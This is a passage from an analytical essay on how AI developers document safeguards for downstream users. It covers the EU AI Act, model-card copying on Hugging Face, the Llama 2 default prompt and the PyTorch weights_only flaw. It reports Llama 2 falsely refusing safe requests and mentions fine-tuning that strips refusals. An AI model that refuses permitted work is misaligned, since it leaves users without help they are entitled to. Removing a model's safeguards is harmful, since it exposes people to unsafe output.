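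The documents are weakest on when a downstream developer should change a safeguard. OpenAI's advice about extra protections begins "In some contexts", but the passage doesn't specify the contexts or the protections. Its advice to filter the chain of thought is firmer and has the most complete rationale in the three documents, but it doesn't cover exceptions, such as a closed research tool whose users need the raw text.

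| Document | Purpose | Threat model | Failure modes | When to change the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss card | Given for instruction ranking and for leaving the chain of thought untrained | Detailed for skilled attackers who fine-tune, thin for accidents | Measured: users override system messages more easily than in o4-mini | Extra safeguards needed "in some contexts" |
| Meta, Prompt Guard 2 guide | Given, with both attacks defined | Types of attack, but not the attacker's skill or resources | 512-token limit; "slightly lower attack-prevention rate" in the smaller version | Smaller version suits English text and limited hardware; fine-tune on the application's data |
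| Thinking Machines, Inkling post | Given for the release as a whole | Someone removes the refusals by fine-tuning | Refusals are not "a durable safeguard" | Covers the company's own future releases only |

### What European law gives downstream developers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, meaning the upstream developers of models that can do many different tasks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the EU market when the duties began, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025).

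Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires a provider to give documentation to anyone who intends to build its model into an AI system. The documentation must give recipients "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, help them comply with the Act, and contain at least the items in Annex XII. Providers may still protect their trade secrets. The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the text as amended up to 27 July 2026.

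The list on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page covers a model's intended tasks, use policies, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence and software requirements, along with the tools needed to integrate it. It also covers the training data, including where it came from and how the provider selected it. The list doesn't include the model's safeguards, the threats they address or the reasons for choosing them, so a provider could cover all of it with a factual specification sheet.

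The general duty to explain limitations might also require providers to disclose where safeguards fail. If a model's refusals fail in Spanish, a company building a Spanish-language product arguably needs to understand that limitation. The case for requiring providers to explain why they chose a safeguard is weaker, because a company can understand that a filter misses certain requests without knowing why the provider preferred it to another filter.

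Many open-weight models are exempt from even this duty. The exemption covers models released under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute them, provided that the weights and information about the architecture and use are public. It doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". Chae and colleagues explain that the law presumes a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations.

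This probably exempts gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reports that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision commonly used in training, so the total can be estimated as follows:

2,100,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

The true figure is probably well below this, because chips rarely run at full speed, although training at lower precision would raise the maximum. OpenAI released the model under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. Article 53(1)(b) therefore doesn't require OpenAI to tell downstream developers anything about the model, unless the usage policy affects the open-source exemption or the Commission treats the model as a systemic risk for another reason. If OpenAI is exempt, the warnings about system messages and hidden reasoning are voluntary.

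The exemption makes some sense for facts, since anyone can inspect a published model's architecture. But nobody can work out from the weights the reasons for a developer's choices, such as why OpenAI left the chain of thought alone. Of the 500 models in Chae and colleagues' survey, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, so the exemption could apply to a large share of the models that developers download. It may also discourage companies from restricting harmful uses, because a company that writes binding limits on them into its licence could lose the exemption and face more paperwork than one that allows everything.

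### Reasons written for regulators

Providers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In the Code's *Model Documentation Form*, tick boxes beside each item show which of three recipients it is meant for: the AI Office, national authorities, and downstream providers, meaning companies that build the model into their systems. One item, "Decision rationale", covers "how and why key design choices were made in model training". It is ticked for the AI Office and national authorities, but not for downstream providers.

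Downstream providers receive a general description of how the model provider cleaned and filtered its data, but not of its measures for detecting unsuitable sources, such as illegal content, or of the assumptions behind the model's design. A company could therefore learn that a model provider filtered its training data without learning what danger the filter was meant to reduce. Even the authorities get only a brief explanation. The form recommends 200 words for the decision rationale, which is shorter than a full safeguard record and has to cover every key choice in training.

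Some of this material might still reach downstream developers. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires companies that sign it to document all the information in the form by the time they put a model on the market. They must also publish contact details and, normally within 14 days, answer downstream providers' requests for further information they need to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations. A clinic's software supplier could ask, for example, whether the provider had tested its refusals on questions about overdoses, and with what results. The supplier has a weaker claim to the reasons for the design, but the provider should already have a short account of them on file and could share it with little effort. The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation. It has the same open-source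 exemption as the Act.

The most detailed requirement to give reasons applies only to models with systemic risk. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report before release. The report must justify the claim that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". It must also describe each safety measure, its limitations and how it meets the Code's requirements. The report includes the system prompt, the topics the model should refuse, and the provider's assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into their systems.

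These requirements cover most of a safeguard record, including the conditions for change, which the public documents handle poorly. But the report goes to the AI Office, and this part of the Code gives downstream developers no right to see it. A separate measure on public transparency calls for published summaries where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so developers may see some of the reasoning in shortened form. A filter's purpose would rarely need to stay confidential, unlike the details of a successful attack.

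California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Chae and colleagues, it mainly requires large developers to publish a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. This requirement applies to companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Downstream developers can read the protocol, but it covers how a company manages risk in general and needn't explain why a particular filter has a particular threshold. Chae and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't reach most open-weight models, because only a few known models, all closed, appear to exceed the compute threshold.

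| Duty | Reasons or facts | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Mostly facts, with a general duty to explain limitations | Companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, unless the open-source exemption applies |
| Model Documentation Form | Facts and some reasons | Downstream providers get facts; authorities can also request the reasons |
| Model Report for systemic-risk models | Both, including when the reasons would stop holding | The AI Office |
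| California's SB 53 | The company's general method for managing catastrophic risk | The public |

### Checking a developer's own account

Developers have an incentive to make their safeguards look good. Critics call disclosures or test scores "safetywashing" when they create an appearance of safety without improving it. More documentation could make this worse, since a company can fill a template with true but unimportant statements. In their November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues count at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These frameworks describe what the companies intend to do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also conclude that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm.

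*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta had a safety framework when it released its Llama 4 models but published no assessment of the models against it, and that the framework didn't commit the company to publishing one. The paper argues that outsiders had no way to verify whether companies followed such frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. It dates from July 2025, just before the European duties began. The AI Office can now ask for more information, but downstream developers are in much the same position as before.

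OpenAI reported that gpt-oss is worse than o4-mini at resisting users. This finding is useful and probably honest, since an admission of weakness is usually more believable than a boast. But gpt-oss is free, while OpenAI sold access to o4-mini, so the admission hurt the company less than it might seem.

A developer's motives are harder to check than its factual claims. If the laboratory behind the medical filter writes that it rejected a keyword list because the list blocked most questions about painkillers, outsiders cannot confirm that this was the real reason. Perhaps the team ran out of time. But anyone can run a keyword list on the same questions and count how many it blocks. A downstream developer mostly needs to know whether the list works, so a rationale can be useful even if it makes its author look good, as long as it includes a testable claim. A rationale that says only "we chose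 the most responsible approach" does not include one.

Chae and colleagues suggest that selective disclosure would be harder to sustain if a developer's model card, use policy and licence had to be consistent. This requirement would catch some careless contradictions, such as Qwen's unlinked policy. It would be less effective against deliberate safetywashing, because the same company writes all three documents and can make them consistently misleading. Their other proposals (independent audits, verification by the sites that host models, and tests by the wider community) are stronger because they involve people outside the company.

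*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists on 27 ways of reducing risk. Independent audits before release were among the three that stood out, along with risk assessments before release and the sharing of incident and security information. The survey measured expert opinion, so it isn't evidence that audits catch misleading documentation.

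Both companies that tested tampered models also consulted outsiders. OpenAI asked two organisations and an individual expert to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It also says which urgent ones it declined. Thinking Machines gave four organisations early access to Inkling, each to look for a different kind of problem. These reviews are better evidence than a company's word alone, but each company chose its reviewers and summarised their findings, so a developer who relies heavily on the results should look for the reviewers' own reports.

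A hosting site could more easily check that the files named in a safeguard record exist and that the record's test command gives the stated result. Testing how well safeguards resist tampering would be much harder. Casper and colleagues point out that there is no standard procedure for such tests, that they take a lot of computing, and that a site may host thousands of models. They also worry that developers could pass a narrow test with a superficial safeguard. A site that awarded badges for documentation would face a similar problem, especially if it counted keywords, because developers could add the word "capabilities" without testing a filter.

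Open weights make community testing easier, since anyone can download the model and try to break it, but there are sometimes legal obstacles. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise to leave good-faith safety researchers alone, and that some use licence terms or technical barriers against them. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to models with systemic risk, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

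The Code also limits cherry-picking by requiring the Model Report to include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection is a good idea, but five is a small sample. If a safeguard fails 2% of the time, five examples have only about a 10% chance of including a failure (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and a downstream developer who has the test questions and the model can generate one.

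## Keeping the record attached to copies and derivatives

A safeguard record can only influence developers who receive it, and many developers get a model from someone other than the laboratory that made it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries on Hugging Face who compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, which trains its own models. Someone who downloads a repackaged model will naturally look for warnings on the intermediary's page, which the original developer doesn't control.

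### What happens to the files

Suppose a clinic's software supplier fine-tunes the invented health assistant on its own messages. The laboratory's repository holds the weights, some configuration files, a model card, a licence, the safeguard record and the folder containing the medical filter. The supplier's training program loads only what it needs to run the model. After training, it saves the new weights and uploads them to a new repository.

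| File in the laboratory's repository | What usually happens |
|---|---|
| Weights | Training changes them |
| Configuration, including the prompt format | The program copies it, sometimes with changes |
| Model card | The program writes a new one, or the supplier does |
| Licence, safeguard record, filter folder | They stay behind unless someone copies them by hand |

On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file called `README.md` with structured metadata at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, many libraries add metadata automatically when a developer uploads a model. Some write the whole card. On the card for a model called *transformers*, the only text under "Intended uses & limitations" is "More information needed". The card also describes the model as trained "from scratch", which is probably wrong, because a tag on the card indicates supervised fine-tuning, and that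 normally starts from an existing model. The card still contains a hidden comment with instructions for the developer to proofread and complete the card and then delete the comment. Hugging Face recommends filling in as many sections as possible, but developers can publish a model without any card, according to its *LLM Course documentation*.

Someone who copies the whole repository gets both the card and the record, but parts of either may stop being true once the new owner changes the model.

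### What the counts show

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, 67% of which had a model card. When a parent model and its derivative both had cards, the parent's was roughly twice as long on average, a difference of about 5,000 characters. That implies about 10,000 characters for parents and 5,000 for derivatives, both well above the average of 3,576 for all cards. This is probably because the comparison counts a parent once for each derivative, so a few companies with long cards and thousands of derivatives strongly affect the averages.

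About 30% of derivatives had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". These phrases appeared on fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-on files that adjust a model's weights), but not on compressed or merged models.

A derivative's card can be shorter than its parent's without being worse. It might omit the benchmark tables and keep every warning, or replace several pages with a link to the parent. The lengths cover whole cards, so we can't tell from them whether the missing text was safety information.

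Counts of risk sections are more specific, but two papers from the same research group seem to disagree about them. Both use a snapshot from July 2024, in which 64,116 of 461,181 cards had a section on risks. In the RiskRAG paper, Rao and colleagues report that 96% of those sections were copied from a set of 2,672 cards. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, report that 85% lacked substantive information. The two figures are compatible, because most of the "copies" are identical only in the sense that nobody had replaced the template's instructions. Subtracting one count from another gives this breakdown:

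| Risk section | Cards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled template | 52,983 | 82.6% |
| Other sections without substance, mostly pointers to another card | 1,465 | 2.3% |
| Real content that repeats another card | 6,996 | 10.9% |
| Real content, counted once | 2,672 | 4.2% |

Developers therefore passed on real risk text in about 11% of the sections, not 96%. Copying is still common when a section has content, since 72% of those 9,668 sections repeated another card, but unfilled templates are a much bigger problem.

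Some of the copying is probably harmless. A company that releases one model in five sizes can reasonably use the same risk section for all of them, but the counts group this with cases where an unrelated developer pastes the parent model's warnings into the card for a modified version. Pointers to another model card may also be more useful than their classification suggests, if that card is good.

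The share of cards with substantive risk content fell from 13% (4,179 of 32,111) in an October 2022 snapshot to 2% by July 2024. The number of such cards more than doubled, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold. Rao and colleagues suspect that the cards for newer models, which are often fine-tuned from well-known ones, reuse sections from the original models' cards. Reuse could explain why a smaller share of sections are unique, but not why a smaller share have any content, since a copied warning still counts as content. Automatic templates seem a better explanation for the drop in content.

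A developer who finds an empty card can still look for the parent model's card if the derivative's metadata names the parent. Some publishers leave this link out because they don't know about it. In *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, julien-c, a Hugging Face employee, proposed adding the `base_model` field to a model repackaged by bartowski, who publishes many compressed models. Bartowski liked the result and promised to include the field from then on.

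When a publisher doesn't name a model's parent, others may have to infer it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes doing this from the names of the settings in the model's configuration file. According to the paper, methods based on family trees become unreliable for merged models, which combine the weights of several parents. Inferring the parent could help a developer find a useful model card, but it could also lead them to the card of the wrong model.

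### When a copied record becomes false

The clinic's supplier might copy the laboratory's record into its own repository after fine-tuning the model on Spanish messages and leaving out the filter folder. The copied sentences would go out of date in different ways.

| Sentence in the laboratory's record | Status in the supplier's repository |
|---|---|
| "We rejected a keyword list because it blocked most questions about painkillers." | Still true of the laboratory's decision |
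| "We removed instructions for making poisons from the training data." | True of the laboratory's data, but perhaps not of the supplier's |
| "The model refuses 95% of direct requests for dangerous doses." | Unknown until someone tests the new weights |
| "The filter catches 450 of 500 harmful requests." | Still true of the English test, but no guide to Spanish |
| "The filter is in the folder `request_filter`." | False |

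The reasons last longest because they describe a decision the laboratory has already made. The supplier may find that a keyword list works better in Spanish, but that wouldn't change why the laboratory rejected one. Any change to the weights can make the refusal rate out of date. The last sentence became false even though nobody changed the model. It may be the most dangerous, because a developer who trusts it will think a filter is running when there is none.

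Harmless training data can weaken refusals too, so the supplier can't show that the refusal rate still holds by pointing out that its messages contain nothing about poisons. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tries to score how much risk each training example adds. *Q-resafe* (2025) tests models after fine-tuning at three levels of risk. The highest uses 10 to 100 harmful examples, the middle uses 10 examples that change the model's identity, and the lowest uses one pass through UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations. The paper also measures how compression affects safety, so a repackager who adds no training data still has a reason to retest.

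But the copied rate could also be right, so "unknown" is a more accurate label than "false". Some derivatives don't need a test. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) drew its sample from about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small language models, and the sample included models with their refusals deliberately removed. A sentence about refusals copied from the parent's card would be wrong for any of those models.

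A record can become misleading when a derivative supports fewer languages than its parent or moves to a new one. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives usually list fewer languages than their parents and tend to drift towards English. A parent's claim to work safely in 20 languages may therefore be copied to a derivative whose developer only cares about one. The clinic's supplier, by contrast, is moving to a language in which the laboratory did not test the filter. Even if the supplier restores the missing folder, it won't know the filter's catch rate in the new language.

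Upstream developers can prevent some of these errors by writing sentences that stay true when copied. "The model refuses 95% of direct requests" may be false on another model's page, so they can instead write "Health Assistant 2.1 refused 95% of direct requests in our March 2026 test." Readers of the copy can then see that the result is for a different model.

### Remedies in use and remedies on paper

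| Remedy | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the parent's card | In use | Some publishers omit it |
| AI bill of materials | Formats and tools exist | Most safety fields are empty |
| Signed record | Research prototypes | A signed statement can still be wrong |
| Licence that requires its terms to travel | In use | Many developers ignore it |
| Licence that requires a model card | Proposed | Untested |
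| Safety card for derivatives | Proposed | Takes a lot of work to fill in |

A link to the parent model is the easiest remedy. When a publisher fills in the `base_model` field, Hugging Face shows the parent on the new model's page and works out whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a compressed version. For compressed versions, the *Hub documentation* recommends a separate repository that links to the original and describes differences in performance. A link also avoids stale copies, because readers see the original text on the parent's page.

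However, the field identifies a repository, not a particular version. If the laboratory later rewrites its card for version 3, the supplier's link will lead to a description of a model the supplier never used. The laboratory can reduce this problem by keeping each version of the record at a permanent address. It could also put that address in the configuration file, which training programs normally copy. Before relying on this, the laboratory should check that common programs keep a line they don't recognise.

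A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. SPDX and CycloneDX are established formats for ordinary software, and both have begun to add fields for AI models and datasets. A company could use such a file to automatically block any model whose safeguard record is missing.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) measured how much information these files contain by generating one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The files were made with an open-source tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, which collects whatever it can find in a model's repository. All the files had the required technical fields, but only 16.74% had anything under technical limitations and 9.76% under safety risks. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained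 more than placeholder text.

None of the files had an entry for intended use or ethical considerations. Model cards often discuss intended use, so the zero count probably reflects the tool's failure to extract it more than developers' failure to write it. The study measures what one tool could assemble, so it isn't a survey of what developers publish in these formats. Still, it suggests that a better format won't help much while the model cards used to fill it are empty.

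A signature could help developers check whether a record belongs to the model they are using. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. If the laboratory signs a record that includes the hash of the weights, the supplier's software can confirm who signed the record and that it describes those exact weights. After fine-tuning, the hashes no longer match, and the software can warn that the record describes another model. The warning would appear even if the change did no damage, and the signature can't show that the recorded refusal rate was accurate.

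Erfan and colleagues mention several similar research systems. AIBoMGen produces signed bills of materials during training, with hashes of the files involved. Atlas and Laminator use secure hardware to help verify how a model was made or what properties it has. Chae and colleagues list signed model cards only as future work, along with platforms that automatically pass information about a model's origin to its derivatives.

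Licences can require people to pass information on. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to give recipients a copy of the agreement, which includes restrictions on use. Laufer and colleagues compared licences in 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that about 48,000 pairs (15%) had different licences. The changes were usually from commercial or restrictive licences to more open ones. When developers replaced the Gemma licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's use restrictions.

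The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences let people do almost anything with a model as long as they keep the licence text and the copyright notice, but even these are often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of models under such licences lacked the full licence text. Among applications using models that came with both the text and a notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

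*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licence labels along 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. Licences written for machine learning, which may prohibit uses such as surveillance, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence. Of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence, 314 had dropped the label. Some of these applications may still comply with the licence. The study tracks labels, not full legal texts, and an application that downloads StarCoder from Hugging Face when it runs may not be redistributing the model at all. But a developer who reads only the application's licence still won't learn of the restrictions.

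Developers drop notices that a licence requires, but the comparison with ordinary software suggests that a voluntary safeguard record may still survive. In the *Permissive-Washing* audit, 74.2% of applications on GitHub had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 3.2% of models. Copyleft licences, which require derivatives to keep the same terms, survived 39% of the steps from model to application in the later study, which cites decades of software tools that support them. Habits and tools seem to matter at least as much as the legal duty. Unlike a copyright notice, a safeguard record can also help a developer fix a problem.

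Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 that replaces the copyright notice with a model card. If the duty to preserve notices then applied to the card, removing the card would breach the licence. Developers who changed the model could also have to distribute text that their changes had made false, unless they could present it clearly as the parent model's card and add their own.

The safety card proposed after the 500-model survey deals with derivatives more directly. In its origin section, developers would record the base model and exact version, any further pretraining or merging, and other models whose outputs shaped this one. A model trained on another's answers can pick up its refusal behavior without sharing its weights, so naming only the base model could leave out an important influence. In the alignment section, developers would record which kinds of safety training they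 used, whether people or an AI system supplied the feedback, and how much of any AI feedback people checked.

The card's safety claims apply only to one release. Developers of derivatives may refer to the parent's card but not copy it word for word. They have to document changes to the model's origin and alignment, rerun the safety tests after significant modifications, and say which parts of the old card are still valid. These rules would prevent most of the errors in the clinic example if people followed them. But the card is several pages of boxes and blanks, and the developers of 52,983 models didn't fill in even a single risk section. Large companies might complete the card, but a hobbyist who has just compressed a model for a laptop probably won't.

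For a small derivative, a short note would cover the most urgent points:

> "We fine-tuned this model from Health Assistant 2.1 on Spanish clinic messages. The laboratory's record for that version explains its medical filter, but this repository does not include the filter. We have not retested the model's refusals."

A training program could fill in the parent model's name and version automatically and check whether the filter folder was missing. The supplier would have to answer questions about the tests, and the program could block the model's upload until they did.

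## Telling downstream developers when a safeguard changes or fails

A record of a safeguard can become outdated even if it reaches every copy of the model. Upstream developers later loosen safeguards, repair them, or discover that they never fully worked, and people with older copies need to be told. Meta had to announce such a change within months of releasing Llama 2.

### Llama 2's default prompt

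Meta released the Llama 2 models in July 2023 with example code that put a system prompt before every conversation unless the developer supplied a different one. Among other things, the prompt asked the model to be "helpful, respectful and honest" and to avoid harmful, toxic or illegal content. Users quickly ran into false refusals. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary on the release, called a claimed false-refusal rate of 0.05% "clearly very false".

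Later that year Meta stopped using the prompt by default. In a notice on the front page of its *Llama 2* repository, the company attributed the change to user feedback and explained that "overly broad instructions to be cautious" can cause false refusals. It kept the prompt as an example for anyone who wanted to experiment with it.

Meta gave a clear reason but cited only "evaluation and analysis" to support it, without any results. Developers couldn't tell how many false refusals the change would prevent or how many harmful answers it might allow. A fuller version of the notice, preserved on the Chinese hosting site OpenI, adds that developers should still use safety classifiers to catch unsafe output. This suggests that Meta saw some remaining risk, but Meta didn't say how large it was.

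Outside researchers supplied some of the missing numbers. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested the largest Llama 2 chat model with and without the prompt, using 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 similar requests that are unsafe. Their paper, *XSTest*, reports that Meta removed the prompt in response to an early version of the findings and other criticism.

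| Response | With the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe requests fully refused | 38% | 14% |
| Safe requests partly refused | 21.6% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe requests fully refused | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| Unsafe requests partly refused | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The model fully answered 70% of the safe requests without the prompt and 40% with it. It didn't fully answer any unsafe request in either case, although partial refusals rose from one to five without the prompt. On these figures, the prompt did more harm than good. But with zero full answers in 200 unsafe requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The test also used single English questions with no jailbreaks, so it didn't measure how much the prompt helped against a determined user. It covered only Meta's original weights, and the prompt might matter more or less in a fine-tuned copy.

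In 2023, a developer deciding what to do needed rates like these for the size of model they were running, results under attack, and a list of the other safeguards in their product. The right choice could easily vary between companies. When a request put violent words in a safe setting, such as a video game, the model fully refused 96% of the time with the prompt and 60% of the time without it. A games company would have had to do more than delete the prompt to prevent these refusals. A company with no output classifier might reasonably have kept the prompt until it had one.

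Meta also didn't explain who would be affected. A developer who relied on the default and then updated the example code lost the prompt without changing their own program. A developer who had pasted the prompt into a product kept it, along with its false refusals, and would have needed to be told to delete it.

The notice didn't reach every copy of the code. Some developers' copies have it on the front page, but another still shows Meta's text without it, probably because someone copied it before Meta wrote the notice. The missing notice doesn't prove that this copy's code still adds the prompt. GitHub's *Update README.md*, a proposed edit to the original front page, shows that Meta later moved its updates to a separate file and then retired the repository in favour of new ones.

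The old prompt also remained in other people's documentation. TheBloke, a prolific publisher of compressed models, printed it in full on the card for a version of Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. That version of the card is undated and may predate the withdrawal. It also omits the special markers that Meta's own card, reproduced further down the same page, requires around the prompt. A clearer example is torchtune, a fine-tuning library released in 2024. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.llama2._prompt_template* uses the prompt's opening line to illustrate a system message, though not as a default.

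Advice about prompts can also be wrong for a newer model. *Suggested System Prompt*, a copy of Meta's guidance for Llama 4, recommends adding a system prompt to reduce false refusals. A developer who had learned in 2023 only that system prompts cause refusals would draw the wrong conclusion about Llama 4. A notice should therefore state which models and exact wording it applies to.

### PyTorch's safeguard for loading files

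Many developers use the PyTorch software library to build and run AI models. Its `torch.load` function opens saved model files, and for years it relied by default on pickle, Python's standard tool for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can make Python import and run any function. Someone who publishes a model file can therefore hide a command in it that runs on the computer of anyone who loads it, before the model produces any output.

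PyTorch's developers added a setting called `weights_only` to prevent this. With the setting on, `torch.load` accepts only a short list of data types, such as text, lists and the arrays of numbers that make up a model's weights. The documentation adds that the restricted loader can't import anything new while reading a file. The commit message, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, explains in one sentence that the developers added the setting because Python's usual loader allows arbitrary code to run. But they left it off by default, presumably because many existing files held other kinds of data and would have stopped loading.

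PyTorch's developers turned on `weights_only`, a setting that restricts what a model file can do when it is loaded, by default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. PyTorch had warned users of the change since version 2.4. *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement posted on PyTorch's forum in November 2024, calls pickle "inherently unsafe" and cites a recent attack on computing clusters by an intern at ByteDance. Some developers then found that their files no longer loaded, and the quickest fix was to turn the setting off again. This was reasonable for files they had made themselves, but it meant that a stranger's file could again run malicious code when loaded.

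In April 2025 developers learned that a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only` on, a flaw found by the researcher Ji'an Zhou. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and had a severity of 9.3 out of 10. In a report reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, Zhou pointed out that PyTorch's documentation described the setting as safe, so people who knew about the danger would rely on it. The flaw mattered most to careful developers, who might have opened a stranger's file only because they trusted the setting.

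PyTorch had fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, about 11 weeks before the advisory, so anyone who had updated promptly was already protected. But developers who stayed on 2.5.1 and turned the setting on by hand, hoping to get the new default's protection without updating, were still vulnerable.

Projects that depend on PyTorch responded in different ways:

- Lightning AI, which makes a tool for training models, let its users choose the setting and otherwise left the default to PyTorch. Users who don't choose are therefore only as safe as their version of PyTorch.
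- In May 2025 people posted on PyTorch's forum about adding the fixes to version 2.1.2, which suggests that somebody couldn't easily update.
- Debian's long-term-support team posted a notice in December 2025, more than seven months after the advisory, which OSV's record links to.
- In 2026 onnxruntime, a program for running models, began turning the setting on explicitly.

The message for onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints (#28097)* documents the change well, explaining the danger and listing how the default changed between versions. A follow-up, *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls (#28421)*, covers two places that the first change left alone. But if PyTorch is too old to have the `weights_only` setting, the new code falls back to ordinary loading. On later versions up to 2.5.1, the setting stops ordinary malicious files but not those that exploit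 Zhou's flaw, so full protection still requires updating PyTorch.

### What a useful notice contains

A downstream developer who receives a notice first has to work out whether it affects them. If it does, they need a step they can take immediately and a way to check that the repair worked. The table compares Meta's notice with the public description of the PyTorch flaw in *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

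| Part | Meta's notice about the prompt | Advisory on the PyTorch flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The default prompt is gone | A file can run code despite the setting |
| Versions affected | Llama 2, with a link to the code change | 2.5.1 and earlier, fixed in 2.6.0 |
| Reason | False refusals caused by broad instructions | The general type of flaw |
| Who is exposed | Not given | People who load a model with the setting on |
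| Interim measure | Keep using safety classifiers (fuller version only) | Not given |
| Test that confirms the repair | Not given | Not given |

The advisory has much better version information than Meta's notice. Its database entry is machine-readable, so a company can automatically search its systems for every copy of PyTorch 2.5.1. Meta's notice has a better explanation of the reason. The PyTorch description is only three sentences long and includes no advice for people who can't update yet. They could have loaded files only from sources they trusted, or used safetensors, a format that stores numbers without instructions.

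A test is worth including because first repairs sometimes fail. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines vulnerabilities that needed several patches, and notes that developers may not realise at first that a patch is incomplete or creates a new problem. Of these repairs, 31.7% took more than a day from the first patch to the last, although some of the delay came from porting a fix to other versions.

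Suppose the laboratory with the invented medical filter finds that it skips long messages. A complete notice could still be short:

> "Medical request filter 2.1 and earlier do not check messages over 2,000 characters, because the program drops them before scoring. Version 2.2 scores them in pieces. This affects you if your users can send messages that long. Until you update, you can reject those messages. After updating, you can run `test_long.py` to check that the filter blocks long harmful requests. Version 2.2 should block 45 of the 50 in the test, while version 2.1 blocks none."

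PyTorch's more recent release notes clearly explain who is affected by a change. The *pypi torch 2.11.0* notes cover a function that downloads and runs code from online repositories. By default, it used to do this for untrusted repositories with only a warning, and it now asks the user to confirm. The notes describe the old and new behaviour, specify which users must change their code, and state that the change doesn't affect anyone who had already chosen one of the other options.

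An advisory covers the product with the flaw, but many downstream developers sell other products that contain it. They can use VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) to tell their own customers whether the flaw affects those products. A VEX statement gives a product one of four statuses for a particular vulnerability: "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". A developer who chooses "not affected" has to justify it, for example by explaining that the product never runs the vulnerable code. A company whose product contains PyTorch 2.5.1 but loads only its own built-in model might explain that an attacker can't control the model file.

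This format would need some care with safeguards. The clinic's software supplier did not keep the medical filter when it fine-tuned the health assistant, so it could truthfully declare its model "not affected" by the long-message flaw. A customer might take that as good news, so the supplier would have to state in the justification that the model has no filter at all.

### Reasons in the change history

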